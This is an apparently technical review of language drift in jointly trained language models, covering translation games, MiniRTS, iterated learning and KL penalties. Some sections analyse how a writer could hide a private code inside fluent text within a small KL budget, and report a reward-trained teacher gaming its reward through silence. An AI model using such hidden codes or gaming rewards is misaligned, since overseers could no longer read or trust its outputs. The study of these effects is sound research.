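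English has thousands of words that a given task doesn't need. In Lee and colleagues' translation game, the use of "punk" for "child" could have begun as an accident of this kind, though the examples don't show how it began. Shenfeld and colleagues' principle gives limited protection against such a change because it compares solutions to the same task. A co-trained reader changes the writer's task each time it adapts, and the nearest solution to the new task may be slightly further from English than the last.

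### One vocabulary for many tasks

Training on several tasks reduces the number of codes that work. In the farm example, if a co-trained reader only has to tell cattle from sheep, 84 of the 256 ways of assigning words allow a perfect score, since the only requirement is that no word for the cow or bull is also used for the ewe or ram. If the reader must sometimes tell males from females instead, and the writer does not know which question will come, every animal needs its own word, and 24 codes remain.

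Marconato and colleagues prove a general version of this result for fixed rules, showing that a code is optimal only if it works for every task at once. In one experiment, they trained systems on handwritten digits, labeling the arithmetic results but not the digits. One system that learned only from sums scored 99.5 out of 100 on the sums and 0.0 on identifying the digits. When it had to predict both sums and products, it scored 99.8 on the digits.

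Jacob and colleagues instead added a second task with the buttons reversed, so that the triangle calls for blue and the square for red. Each task has its own writer, but both writers share one reader and start with the same habits. The researchers prove that if the reader starts with u above one half, it ends up with the English meanings, however poor the writers are at first. The pair that started at 0.3 and 0.6 would now end up with the English meanings.

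This works because the writers initially send the same messages for tasks that require opposite actions, so their effects on the reader cancel out. While the reader stays unchanged, each writer learns to use the words as the reader already interprets them. The reader starts to change only after that, and its existing bias gets stronger.

But the reversed code still earns the full reward. If the reader takes "red" to mean blue and both writers adjust, every button press is correct in both tasks. A reader that started with u = 0.4 would converge on that code. The second task changes which starting points lead to English, but adding more tasks would not remove a renaming that the models apply consistently to all of them. Jacob and colleagues caution that their proofs cover only the simplest possible models, with one adjustable number each.

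Labelled examples can remove the renamings, because they connect words to things without going through the reward. In the farm game, one labelled animal reduces the 24 codes to 6, a second leaves 2 and a third leaves only English. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) argues that one labelled image of each digit is enough to distinguish between codes that produce the same sums. In practice, labels alone may not be enough. On the addition task with 16 pairs of digits, Marconato and colleagues found that concept labels alone raised the concept score to only 21.5 out of 100 in the best of three systems. Adding a term that encourages even use of all the concepts raised the three systems' scores to 41.5, 88.0 and 98.6.

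Jacob and colleagues tested their idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which players build armies. The writer chose one of 500 common human instructions, such as "attack with dragon", and the reader controlled the units. Since people had written all the instructions, only their meanings could drift. The writer and reader first learned to imitate human players from 76,045 pairs of instructions and actions, and then trained on whether they won. One reader learned with a single writer under the original rules. Another learned with three writers under three sets of rules, which differed in which units were strong against which others.

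To measure drift, the researchers told each reader to build a particular unit, recorded what it built, and added up the probabilities of building the wrong unit across all the unit names. The total was 2.98 for the reader trained on one set of rules and 1.98 for the reader trained on three, which is equivalent to misreading about three names every time and about two, respectively. Training on three sets of rules therefore reduced drift by only about a third. Some of the errors may have come from the imitation stage, since the comparison does not include the reader before reward training.

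Jacob and colleagues also paired both readers with the original writer, which had only imitated people. Under the original rules, the multitask reader won 60.7 percent of its games and the single-task reader won 48.4 percent. The researchers take this as evidence of less drift, but the multitask reader was also the better player when each reader was paired with its own writer, winning 76.5 percent of its games compared with 65.7 percent for the single-task reader. Changing the writer lowered their win rates by 15.8 and 17.3 percentage points, so most of the gap between the two readers could reflect skill at the game.

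Some words drifted more than others. Jacob and colleagues suggest that "swordman" drifted because spearmen are slightly stronger overall than swordmen under the original rules. A reader that builds a spearman when the instruction calls for a "swordman" can therefore do unexpectedly well, and the reward then favours the wrong meaning over the English one.

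## What happened in translation and naming games

Only the meanings of the instructions could drift in MiniRTS, but the grammar can change too in Lee and colleagues' translation game, which goes from French to English and then from English to German. The reward depends only on the German, but every French sentence also has a human English translation, so researchers can measure drift by comparing the intermediate English with it.

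### A reward for the German alone

Lee and colleagues first trained the two models separately on translated TED talks, the writer from French to English and the reader from English to German. Both were small recurrent networks, an older design that processes a sentence one word at a time. The game used Multi30k, a set of 30,000 photographs with captions in several languages. The models trained on the French and German captions, and the researchers used the English ones only to measure drift.

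In this game, z is the writer's English sentence and y is the German caption written by a human. The writer learns by policy gradient from the reward ln p(y | z), while the reader trains alongside it and adapts to its messages.

Before the game, the writer's English scored 27.18 BLEU (on a scale from 0 to 100) against the human captions, and the German at the end of the chain scored 16.30. The table gives both scores after different kinds of training. The language models in the table were trained on either Wikipedia articles or the captions in MS COCO, another set of photographs.

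| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None (before the game) | 27.18 | 16.30 |
| Reader only, writer fixed | 27.18 | 22.37 |
| Reward alone | 12.38 | 24.51 |
| Reward and pictures | 14.20 | 26.23 |
| Reward and language model (Wikipedia) | 21.63 | 26.88 |
| Reward and language model (captions) | 25.05 | 27.66 |
| Reward, language model (Wikipedia) and pictures | 23.65 | 27.87 |
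| Reward, language model (captions) and pictures | 26.24 | 27.86 |

With the reward alone, the German score rose by 8.21 points, while the English score fell by more than half. Training only the reader raised the German score by 6.07 points and left the English unchanged, so most of the improvement required no drift. Adding a language model or pictures to the reward raised both scores, so the writer seems to have drifted from English for some reason other than English being a worse code for the task. Lee and colleagues suggest that the language model keeps the syntax correct and that the pictures narrow the range of languages the two models might settle on.

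### Which words survived

One caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The writer trained on the reward alone produced "a old teaching black watching on the table" and then repeated "table" several times. The reader still wrote "mann", German for "man", although the message didn't contain the word "man".

Across the development captions, this writer used more distinct tokens than before the game (3,197 versus 2,867) but fewer per message (9.2 versus 12.0). Its word distribution was flatter than that of human English, with common words appearing less often. Lee and colleagues suggest that common words may help the reader less because they do little to distinguish captions.

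Adding a measure of how closely the text resembled English to the reward brought back some types of words more than others. For each type of word in the human translations of the TED talks, the next table shows how often the writer used the same word.

| Type of word | Reward alone | With language model | With language model and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "To" | 22% | 55% | 62% |
| Determiners, such as "the" | 57% | 72% | 74% |
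| Nouns | 38% | 39% | 43% |
| Verbs | 17% | 18% | 26% |
| Adjectives | 32% | 21% | 33% |
| Adverbs | 26% | 25% | 29% |

The language model restored much of the grammar but had almost no effect on nouns and verbs, and the writer got fewer adjectives right than before. The writer's version of the example was "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", which is nearly English but no longer mentions that the jacket is black. It also overused common words and added stray quotation marks, which appear often in the texts that language models learn from but rarely in captions. With both the language model and the pictures, the writer produced "an old man in a black jacket looking on the table".

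Fluent English messages could still lose information that garbled ones kept. Another French caption describes an American football player talking to a coach. The reward-only writer's message was garbled but contained the word "american", and the reader correctly wrote "footballspieler" (a player of American football), though it also turned the coach into a second player. The writer with both added rewards wrote "a football player", as the human translator had, and the reader produced "fußballspieler" (a soccer player).

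### Why pictures add what likelihood cannot

With both additions, the writer's reward is

r = ln p(y | z) + β₁ · ln p₀(z) + β₂ · ln p(image | z)

where p₀ is the language model, p(image | z) comes from a model that matches captions to photographs, and β₁ and β₂ are weights.

The language-model term depends only on the text. Suppose that p₀ gives "a punk sits on a rock" half the probability of "a child sits on a rock". With a weight of 1, the term penalizes "punk" by ln 2 ≈ 0.69 more than "child", whether the photograph shows a punk or a child. This can make the word rarer, but it can't train the writer to use it only for punks.

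The picture term depends on the text and the photograph together. If the photograph shows a child, the matching model might give it a probability of 0.8 when the text contains "child" and 0.1 when it contains "punk", so the wrong word lowers the term by ln 8 ≈ 2.08. If the photograph shows a punk, "child" is the word that lowers the term. The matching model is in effect a second reader, which learned English from human captions before the game and doesn't adapt to the writer. A code that swaps the two words would therefore earn less than English, so the reassignment argument for a single co-trained reader doesn't apply here. Lee and colleagues found no cases like "punk" for "child" in the output of the writer trained with both added rewards.

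Matching a caption to a photograph requires a few informative words and very little grammar. This may be why training with pictures but no language model raised the English score only from 12.38 to 14.20. The method also needs a photograph for every training example, so it could be used to check "a child on a rock" but not "the child hopes to be home by six".

The benefit of the pictures is less certain than the table suggests. Lee and colleagues found a statistically significant difference between the writers with and without pictures for every language model they tried, but they compared sentences from one training run of each kind, so their test did not account for variation between runs. With the Wikipedia model, the pictures raised the English score by 2.02 points, and the standard deviation across three runs was 1.25 points without them and 1.91 with them. Changing the language model's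 training text from Wikipedia to captions raised the score by 3.42 points without any pictures. A language model trained on the right kind of text can therefore provide some of the protection.

### Teachers that drift and students that imitate them

Pictures and caption collections are extra human data. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* proposes a way to protect the language without any human data beyond the initial training. Each generation has four steps, with the lengths given here for the translation game:

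1. Copy the current writer and reader, called the students, to make a pair of teachers.
2. Train the teachers together on the task for 4,000 steps, during which their language may begin to drift.
3. Have the teacher writer produce messages for the training inputs, always choosing the most probable next word, and train the student writer to imitate them for only 200 steps.
4. Keep the student writer fixed and train the student reader on the task for 300 steps, so that it adapts to the new messages. The students then become the models to copy in the next generation.

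The method adapts an idea from research on how human language evolves. The linguist Simon Kirby and others have argued that a language becomes more regular as it passes from one generation to the next, because each learner hears only a limited number of examples and has to generalize from them. A pattern that appears in most of a teacher's messages is easy to learn in 200 steps, but one that appears in only a few is likely to disappear.

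In the original theory, each learner starts from nothing. Griffiths and Kalish showed mathematically that the language then comes to reflect the learners' own biases, whatever language the first generation used, so English would be lost. Seeded iterated learning avoids this by starting each student from the previous one, and the first from a model trained on human text. When every student instead started from that first model, the task score soon stopped improving.

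### The naming game

The researchers first tested the method on a naming game small enough to follow every word. Each object has five properties with five possible values each, which makes 3,125 possible objects. The intended language has 25 words, one for each value of each property, and a message consists of five words. If one property is colour, for example, there is exactly one correct word for green. The reader has to work out all five values from the message.

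The language score is the share of words the writer gets right, and the task score is the share of values the reader recovers. The models first learned the language from 10 labelled objects and reached about 65 percent on both scores. They then trained on the task with 30 other objects, and the researchers tested them on the rest.

Training on the task alone raised both scores on the unseen objects, since the initial vocabulary left plenty of room for improvement. But the task score ended higher than the language score, so the reader was recovering some values from the wrong words. Seeded iterated learning scored clearly higher on both. A pair that started from random parameters had a language score close to zero, though its task score was only slightly lower than that of the pair trained on the task alone.

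A grid of values against words shows the drift. If the writer knows the language perfectly, each value has its own word and the filled cells form a diagonal line. The pair that started from random parameters used the same word for several values. The researchers also tracked value 22 during training. Word 22 was its most probable name at first, but word 21 gradually replaced it.

The experiment only worked with scarce labels. When the researchers provided more than 10 labelled objects, the models solved the whole game in the intended language and did not drift.

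Another test varied the length of the steps. Results were best when the teachers trained for a moderate time. Imitation interrupted progress on the task too often when training was very short, and the teachers had already drifted by the end of very long training. Longer imitation did no harm when the students copied only the words the teachers chose, although it should have let them pick up the teachers' oddities too. It did lower the language score when the students copied the teachers' full probabilities for every word, which the researchers take as support for the idea that limited learning filters out drift.

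### The two methods compared on translation

The same study returned to the French, English and German game, with a different way of training the writer. Instead of a policy gradient, the researchers used an approximation that passes a gradient from the reader back through the writer's choice of words. They also tested supervised self-play, in which the models keep practising on the original human translations while they train on the task. It minimizes

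task loss + α · loss on human translations

so a larger α puts more weight on human language. In the table, the last column shows how often a separate image model could use the English message to pick the right photograph from 20, where guessing would succeed 5 percent of the time.

| Training | English BLEU | German BLEU | Right photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before the game) | 29.39 | 15.68 | 21.9% |
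| Task alone | 14.50 | 27.11 | 9.7% |
| Task alone, limited message length | 23.41 | 26.94 | 18.9% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 0.1 | 19.16 | 27.43 | 13.6% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 1 | 29.73 | 27.35 | 23.7% |
| Supervised self-play, α = 5 | 30.84 | 24.64 | 23.5% |
| Seeded iterated learning | 29.40 | 28.29 | 21.7% |

Seeded iterated learning produced the best German and left the English score unchanged. But it beat supervised self-play with α = 1 by less than one point of German BLEU, and supervised self-play did slightly better on both the English score and finding the photograph. A language model assigned higher probability to the English sentences after seeded iterated learning than before the game, but they were no better for finding the photograph.

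The results with limited message length also show that the amount of drift depends on how the writer learns. In this study, the English score fell by about 6 points. It fell by almost 15 in Lee and colleagues' experiment, which used a similar limit and a policy gradient.

An appendix to this study reports a human evaluation with 22 participants, although Brandizzi's review mistakenly says there was none. Participants saw two English sentences at a time and chose the better translation. When they could also see the French, they preferred translations from seeded iterated learning to those from training on the task alone in 88 percent of comparisons, and to those from the writer before the game in 60 percent. Without the French, they preferred the earlier writer's translations to those from seeded iterated learning in 59 percent. Of these preferences, only the one over training on the task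 alone was statistically clear. Participants strongly preferred the human captions to every model's output.

Rare words remained a problem. Seeded iterated learning translated a description of a man in a harness climbing a rock wall as "a man that the datawall of the datad". The translation was already poor before any reward training, when the writer produced "a man named after a rock man".

The protection also lasted only while the procedure continued. When the researchers stopped it partway through and went on with ordinary task training, the English score dropped sharply while the German score kept improving.

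### Bringing back the human examples

The table above reports each method when its German was best, which can hide what happens later. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020) found in *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* that supervised self-play kept the English close to human translations for about 150,000 steps and then suddenly failed. This collapse occurred reliably. A larger α delayed it but made the German worse.

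Seeded iterated learning had a different weakness. Lu and colleagues found that a writer trained this way assigned much lower probability to human translations than one trained by supervised self-play, even though the sentences it wrote scored well as English under a language model. A writer that used only a few safe phrasings would produce both results.

Their remedy was to combine the two methods. The teachers train on the task and the human translations together, and the student writer only imitates its teacher. The combined method avoided the late collapse, matched the German scores of the other two and ended with the best English score. It gave human translations a higher probability than seeded iterated learning did, but a lower one than supervised self-play did. Mixing human translations directly into the students' training data worked less well, and the results depended heavily on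 the proportions.

To look for the cause of the collapse, Lu and colleagues compared the directions in which the two parts of the training would move the writer's parameters. Early in supervised self-play, the directions were unrelated on average. They began to oppose each other when the English collapsed. The combined method did not produce this opposition. One possible reason for the conflict is that the human translations came from TED talks and the task from photo captions, which called for different words. The researchers say they do not know exactly how the conflict leads to drift.

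### From small translators to modern language models

These games are useful because researchers have something to compare each step with. They can freeze the writer, add one term to the reward or stop a method halfway, and see how the English and the German each change. The games are therefore good evidence that models trained together can change the meaning of words, and that fluency and meaning need to be protected separately.

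These experiments provide much less evidence about how often language drift happens in a large pretrained model. Their models had only 256 units in the main layer and were weak translators, so they had a lot to learn from the reward and little knowledge of English to keep them from drifting. A modern model knows far more English, but may also be able to learn subtler codes.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the translation game with a modern language model. The closest work is *Learning to translate by learning to communicate* (2022), in which Downey, Zhou and colleagues placed mBART, a pretrained multilingual model, in a game about images. They wanted to improve translation, not to study drift. One of their two versions beat a baseline without the game in all four languages they tested, including Nepali, which has little training data. A communication game can therefore improve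 a pretrained model's translations, at least when combined with the right training.

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) tests drift more directly, although it has no separate reader. Sullivan and Koller trained three small language models, of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on school mathematics problems. One version of each model imitated worked solutions, and another wrote its own reasoning and received a reward only if the final answer was right. To measure how readable the reasoning was, the researchers cut it off at different points and asked three other language models to guess the answer it was leading to without seeing the question.

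Reasoning from Llama and Gemma was harder for other models to follow after reward training than after supervised training. The summary score was lower by 0.24 for Llama and 0.17 for Gemma, and the gap remained when Sullivan and Koller compared versions with similar accuracy. There was almost no difference for Qwen. In one Llama example, the reasoning confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it. Separately trained copies of Llama and Gemma were also worse at following one another's reasoning after reward training than after supervised training, which suggests that each copy had developed its own patterns.

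Sullivan and Koller propose that drift appears when a model has to discover new behaviour. Qwen could already solve many of the problems, and about two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop after its first answer. Llama and Gemma started with very low accuracy and had to learn much more. The explanation fits the results, but three models and one dataset are too few to establish it. The study also compares against supervised training, not against the models before training, and the guessing test can't distinguish a private use of words from a muddled argument.

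In the same paper, Sullivan and Koller prove that loosening any limit on drift would allow a higher expected reward. As supporting evidence, they cite a report on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero, in which a penalty for mixing languages made the text more readable but lowered performance. However, the proof counts changes in the answers as drift. People sometimes give wrong answers and a perfect model never would, and that difference alone makes the measured drift infinite. The proof therefore doesn't show that keeping reasoning readable must reduce accuracy at the levels that training reaches in practice. In Lee and colleagues' game, the rewards for English and for matching the pictures also improved the German translations.

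## What a KL penalty toward a language model preserves

A KL penalty, which grows as the writer's output distribution moves away from the reference model's, protects fluency well because garbled text has a tiny probability under any good language model. How well it protects meaning depends on whether the reference model receives the same input as the writer and on how much divergence the training allows.

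### The best compromise between reward and closeness

Let r(z) be the reward for text z on a given input, p₀ the reference model and β the weight of the penalty. The writer q maximizes

J(q) = Σ q(z) · r(z) − β · Σ q(z) · ln [q(z) / p₀(z)], both summed over all z

Since r(z) is the same as β · ln exp(r(z)/β), the two sums combine into one:

J(q) = −β · Σ q(z) · ln [q(z) / (p₀(z) · exp(r(z)/β))]

The products p₀(z) · exp(r(z)/β) don't add up to 1, but dividing each of them by their total, Z, gives a probability distribution q*. The objective then becomes

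J(q) = β · ln Z − β · D(q ‖ q*)

The first term is the same for every writer. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals q*, so the best possible writer is

q*(z) = p₀(z) · exp(r(z)/β) / Z

This writer's probability for each text is the reference model's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with p₀ as the prior. Two texts with equal rewards keep the probability ratio they had under the reference model. A text with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero however high its reward. As *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) points out, the penalty therefore only reweights what the original model could already produce. But language models rarely give any text a probability of exactly zero.

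The result also applies to training without an explicit penalty. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, 2024) proves that any method with a comparable trade-off between reward and divergence ends up close to the same solution.

Suppose a reader uses a text to pick one picture out of several, and the reward is the reader's accuracy. Text A, "A girl sits beside a dog", is readable but fits more than one picture. Its probability under the reference model is 0.1 and its reward is 0.7. Text B, "A girl sits beside a kettle", comes from a writer and reader that now use "kettle" to mean a sleeping dog. Its probability is 0.01 and its reward is 0.9. Text C is a garbled string that identifies the picture perfectly, with a probability of 10⁻¹² and a reward of 1.0. Real sentences would have far lower probabilities than A and B, but only the ratios matter here.

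At β = 0.05, the best writer produces B more often than A by a factor of

(0.01 / 0.1) · exp((0.9 − 0.7) / 0.05) = 0.1 · e⁴ ≈ 5.5

The same calculation for C gives 10⁻¹¹ · e⁶, or about 4 × 10⁻⁹. The table repeats it for other values of β.

| β | B relative to A | C relative to A | Most probable text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.27 | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | A |
| 0.1 | 0.74 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | A |
| 0.05 | 5.5 | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | B |
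| 0.01 | 5 × 10⁷ | 107 | B |
| 0.004 | 5 × 10²⁰ | 4 × 10²¹ | C |

One text overtakes another when its advantage in reward is larger than β times its disadvantage in log-probability. B overtakes A once β falls below about 0.087. C overtakes A only when β is below about 0.012, and overtakes B only when β is below about 0.0043. B, a fluent sentence with the wrong word in it, is therefore the most probable of the three over the wide range between 0.0043 and 0.087.

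Raising β would suppress honest improvements as well as B. "A girl sits beside a sleeping dog" might also have a probability of 0.01 and earn 0.9, and the formula would treat it exactly like the sentence about the kettle. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (2024) describes a similar tradeoff, in which the model learns little from the reward if β is large, but can exploit the reward and become incoherent or go off topic if β is small. The paper cites an earlier study in which people judged that summaries first improved and then got worse as models moved further from their starting point.

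### When the reference model does not receive the input

In many systems the reference model is an ordinary language model that assigns a probability to a caption without receiving the picture. Let q(z) be the writer's overall distribution of texts, averaged over all inputs. The logarithm in the penalty then splits into two parts:

ln [q(z | x) / p₀(z)] = ln [q(z | x) / q(z)] + ln [q(z) / p₀(z)]

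Averaged over inputs and texts, this becomes

average penalty = I(x; z) + D(q(z) ‖ p₀(z))

The first term is the mutual information between input and text, which measures how much the text reveals about the input to someone who knows the writer's code. The second measures how much the overall distribution of the writer's texts differs from the reference model's. Neither term depends on whether a text is true of its input.

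Suppose that the bull, cow, ram and ewe from the earlier naming example are equally likely, and that the reference model gives "cow" a probability of 0.4, "bull" 0.2, and "ram" and "ewe" 0.1 each, with the rest going to other words. An English-speaking writer uses each of the four words a quarter of the time. Its average penalty is 1.78 nats (the unit of information for natural logarithms, equal to about 1.44 bits), made up of ln 4 ≈ 1.39 for information about the animal and 0.40 for the difference in word frequencies. If the writer swaps "ram" and "ewe", or moves every word to another animal, it still uses each word a quarter of the time and still identifies every animal. All 24 ways of assigning the words to the animals therefore have the same penalty. With a matching reader they also earn the same reward, so the objective does not favour English.

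Unequal frequencies break the tie, but sometimes against English. On a sheep farm, 70 percent of the animals might be ewes, with each of the other kinds making up 10 percent. The average penalty for writing English would then be 2.09 nats, because the writer would often use "ewe", a word to which the reference model assigns low probability. Swapping the words "ewe" and "cow" would reduce the average to 1.26 nats. The penalty favors using common words for common things, which matches English only when the training inputs resemble the world described in the reference model's training text.

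The split also explains why this kind of penalty makes text less informative. Every nat of information that a caption conveys about its picture adds a nat to the penalty, whether through the ordinary meaning of its words or through a code. Miao and Blunsom had to weaken their penalty for a related reason.

### When the reference model receives the input

If the reference model also receives the input, the penalty compares q(z | x) with p₀(z | x), so swapping the names of two animals changes the penalty. Suppose the reference model names each animal correctly with probability 0.85 and gives each of the three wrong names 0.05. A writer that uses standard English incurs a penalty of ln(1/0.85) ≈ 0.16 nats per animal, while one that has swapped "ram" and "ewe" incurs ln(1/0.05) ≈ 3.0 nats for every sheep. With β = 0.05, the swap would have to produce about 0.14 more reward per sheep to offset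 its larger penalty, but with a reader that makes the same swap, it produces the same reward as standard English.

The penalty pulls the writer toward the reference model's description of each input, which may be wrong. If the reference model calls every sheep a "ewe", the penalty makes it harder for the writer to learn that some of them are rams. If the reference model tends to mention a ball that isn't in the picture, mentioning it too lowers the writer's penalty. People have never described activations, so engineers have to create a reference model for them with a warm start, and the penalty then preserves whatever the reference model learned from it.

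The KL penalty only weakly discourages hidden codes. If the reference model uses the two openings from the earlier example, "A girl sits" and "There is a girl sitting", equally often for every picture, a writer that uses them to signal whether the dog is asleep incurs a KL divergence of ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats. At β = 0.05 this reduces the reward by 0.035, so the code is worthwhile even if it makes the reader only slightly more accurate.

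### How much a small divergence allows

Engineers often measure KL divergence per token, which can make a substantial divergence look negligible. At 0.05 nats per token, a 150-token explanation has a total divergence of 7.5 nats. Picking one particular text from N equally likely ones requires a divergence of ln N nats, so 7.5 nats is enough to pick one text from about 1,800 (e^7.5). A writer could use that choice to send the answers to ten yes-or-no questions in an explanation that looks ordinary.

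If the reference model doesn't receive the input, the 7.5 nats of KL divergence have to cover everything the text conveys about the input, including the honest part. If the reference model does receive the input, the writer can use all 7.5 nats to depart from the description the reference model would have given.

An average also puts no limit on any single word or text. The writer could use its whole allowance on one word with a probability of 1 in 1,800, such as "kettle" where a dog should be, and otherwise follow the reference model exactly. It could also produce the garbled text C, which uses 27.6 nats, for one input in four and copy the reference model on the other three, for an average of 6.9 nats.

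### Fluency without understanding in a picture game

Lazaridou and colleagues tested the penalty in their game with pairs of similar scenes. They started with a captioning model, then trained it on whether a co-trained reader picked the right scene. The reference model was the original captioning model, which receives only the target picture. The table compares four writers. A reader who guessed would be right half the time. The last two columns give the message's log-probability under a plain language model and the share of the message's three-word sequences that also occur in human captions.

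| Writer | Co-trained reader | People | Log-probability | Shared sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning model, no reward training | 77% | 78% | −8.63 | 30% |
| Reward, no KL penalty | 82% | 62% | −442.00 | 0% |
| Reward with KL penalty | 79% | 69% | −11.75 | 22% |
| Reward-trained choice among 20 captions | 92% | 81% | −10.18 | 24% |

Without the penalty, the writer described one camping scene with a sentence that began "it is camping" and then repeated "camping" over and over. The penalty removed nearly all of this structural drift, and the writer described the same scene as "mike is sitting on the tent". The sentence is fluent, but Lazaridou and colleagues mark "on" as the wrong word.

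People understood the penalized writer 69 percent of the time and the unpenalized one 62 percent. With 400 human choices for each writer, the gap is only about twice its standard error. The penalized writer still did nine points worse with people than the captioning model it started from, even though it did slightly better with its own reader. Reward training therefore made the captions less useful to people, and the penalty only partly prevented this.

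Training the penalized writer with a frozen reader, which had learned from human captions, also helped, raising human success from 69 to 75 percent. The frozen reader and the penalty each seem to prevent some drift that the other does not. Even with both, the writer performed slightly worse than the original captioning model.

For the writer in the last row, Lazaridou and colleagues instead froze the captioning model, had it propose 20 captions, and trained a small component to choose the one that helped the reader most. This component can make a caption at most 20 times as probable as it was among the captioning model's proposals, so the divergence from those proposals can't exceed ln 20 ≈ 3.0 nats. People understood this writer better than the captioning model, but it described the camping scene as "the tent is in the tree". Lazaridou and colleagues treat this as semantic drift, with "tree"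 used for the ground, but it may instead have been a mistake by the captioning model. In either case, the three-nat limit didn't prevent a fluent but false caption.

A second version of the component also considered the captioning model's probability for each caption. Its messages were more fluent and more similar to human captions, but people did slightly worse with them, at 78 percent. The best version estimated how a reader would respond to each candidate and reached 86 percent.

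### A length penalty with and without a KL penalty

Much of the later training of modern language models rewards correct answers in mathematics and programming, and no one checks whether the text is easy to read. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked for signs that this has made the models' language denser. They collected conversations, coding sessions and essays from nine recent commercial and open models and five smaller ones. They counted features that make sentences harder for people to process, such as stacks of three or more nouns, rare word pairs, and inanimate subjects with verbs that normally need a living subject.

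To separate wording from content, Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back and counted again. The models' original sentences generally had more rare word pairs and more inanimate subjects than the translated versions, and omitted an optional "that" more often. All nine recent models also used more rare word sequences and more inanimate subjects than student essays did. In Olmo, an openly documented family of models, the differences grew from the pretrained model to the version trained to follow instructions, and again to the version trained to reason. Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception to the trend, scoring lower than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons. The researchers didn't ask people to read the texts, so the link to reading difficulty rests on earlier research about each feature.

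These comparisons can't show what caused the change, so the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. A correct sentence in the right format earned a reward of 1, minus a length penalty of λ per token. They trained the model three times with each combination of four λ values (0, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1) and two KL coefficients (0 and 0.04), for 24 runs in total.

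Many of the events allowed a choice between two equally correct forms, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote". The formula for the best writer predicts how the choice should change. If the short form saves Δ tokens, its log-odds against the long form shift by

λ · Δ / β

With Δ = 1 and β = 0.04, the three positive length penalties shift the log-odds by 0.25, 0.75 and 2.5. If the reference model used the short form half the time, the writer would use it 56, 68 or 92 percent of the time. With no KL penalty, the denominator is zero, and only the length of training limits the shift.

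Without the KL penalty, every length penalty above zero led to an almost complete preference for the short form, above 98 percent in both trained constructions with an optional "that". With the KL penalty, the preference rose more gradually as λ increased.

The runs with neither penalty are the most relevant to language drift. Both forms earned the same reward, and the final share of short forms ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the random seed. So chance alone moved a pretrained model from one equally rewarded form to another, as the argument about reassigning words predicts. Under a KL penalty, the best writer would use equally rewarded forms in the same proportions as the reference model.

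The KL penalty also preserves some sensitivity to context. Human speakers tend to include "that" when the words after it are hard to predict. At the optimum, the length penalty raises the log-odds of leaving it out by the same amount in every context. When λ is 0.03, a writer that left out "that" 80 percent of the time in one context and 20 percent in another would move to about 89 and 35 percent.

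The preference for short forms also spread to constructions that the training hadn't included. Models began to leave out "that" in phrases such as "sure that the door was locked", with or without the KL penalty. They also came to prefer "the old house's roof" to "the roof of the old house", but only without the KL penalty. The length penalty didn't shift three other unrelated constructions in either condition, and the model already used the short form of one of them almost every time.

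In this experiment, a program checked that each phrase in the sentence had the right role, so the reward itself protected the meaning. The results show that a KL penalty can slow changes in style, but they provide little evidence about whether it can slow semantic drift when nobody can check the meaning.

### Staying close to an imitator of people

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) object in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a language model only approximates the people whose text it learned from, and that a writer can exploit the difference. Their argument concerns agents in general and starts from the fact that, under KL divergence, two distributions can both be close to a third and still be infinitely far from each other.

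Suppose a careful person would never call a dog a kettle, but a model trained on that person's writing gives the word a probability of 1 percent because the writing doesn't rule it out. The person's divergence from the model is −ln 0.99 ≈ 0.01 nats. A writer that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from it. But the writer calls a dog a kettle one time in a hundred, which the person never does, so its divergence from the person is infinite. Training a language model on human text makes the person's divergence from the model small, and a KL penalty limits the writer's divergence from the model, but neither limits the writer's divergence from the person.

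Cohen and colleagues argue that this gap is most dangerous in new situations. They analyse an ideal Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how a person behaves and gives shorter programs a higher prior probability. For each hypothesis, there is a slightly longer one in which the person behaves the same way until some unprecedented event and then pursues the reward. The two make identical predictions before the event, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish between them. If the change takes 20 bits to describe, the imitator has to keep at least 2⁻²⁰ of its belief, about one part in a million, on hypotheses of the second kind. After the event, an agent can switch to pursuing the reward for a total KL penalty of at most 20 · ln 2 ≈ 13.9 nats, however long it goes on acting.

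More training data helps only by making simple unprecedented events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this improvement is extremely slow. If the argument also applies to explanations, a penalty would be least reliable for descriptions of things no one has described before, which is where people most want it.

To see whether anything similar happens in practice, the researchers simulated a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral, an open language model, wrote the student's lines. A second copy wrote the teacher's lines and was trained with a reward that rose when a separate model rated the student's replies as more positive. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens. The researchers first tried an ordinary per-token KL penalty, but the teacher either learned nothing or, once it found a high-reward strategy, was no longer restrained by the penalty. They therefore built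 the teacher so that its total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed a set limit of 10 or 20 nats.

With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned 0.5, and silence left room for more replies. The teacher used much of its budget on the first few empty turns. After that, Mixtral assigned high probability to further silence, so continuing it used almost none of the budget. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same with moderate success. GPT-3.5, as judge, preferred the untrained teacher to the 20-nat version in 88.7 percent of comparisons and to the 10-nat version in 84.7 percent.

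A budget of 10 nats allows behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 22,000 under the reference model. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that a teacher would keep answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence in even 1 in 22,000 real conversations. They conclude that the trained teacher had probably moved further from people than from Mixtral.

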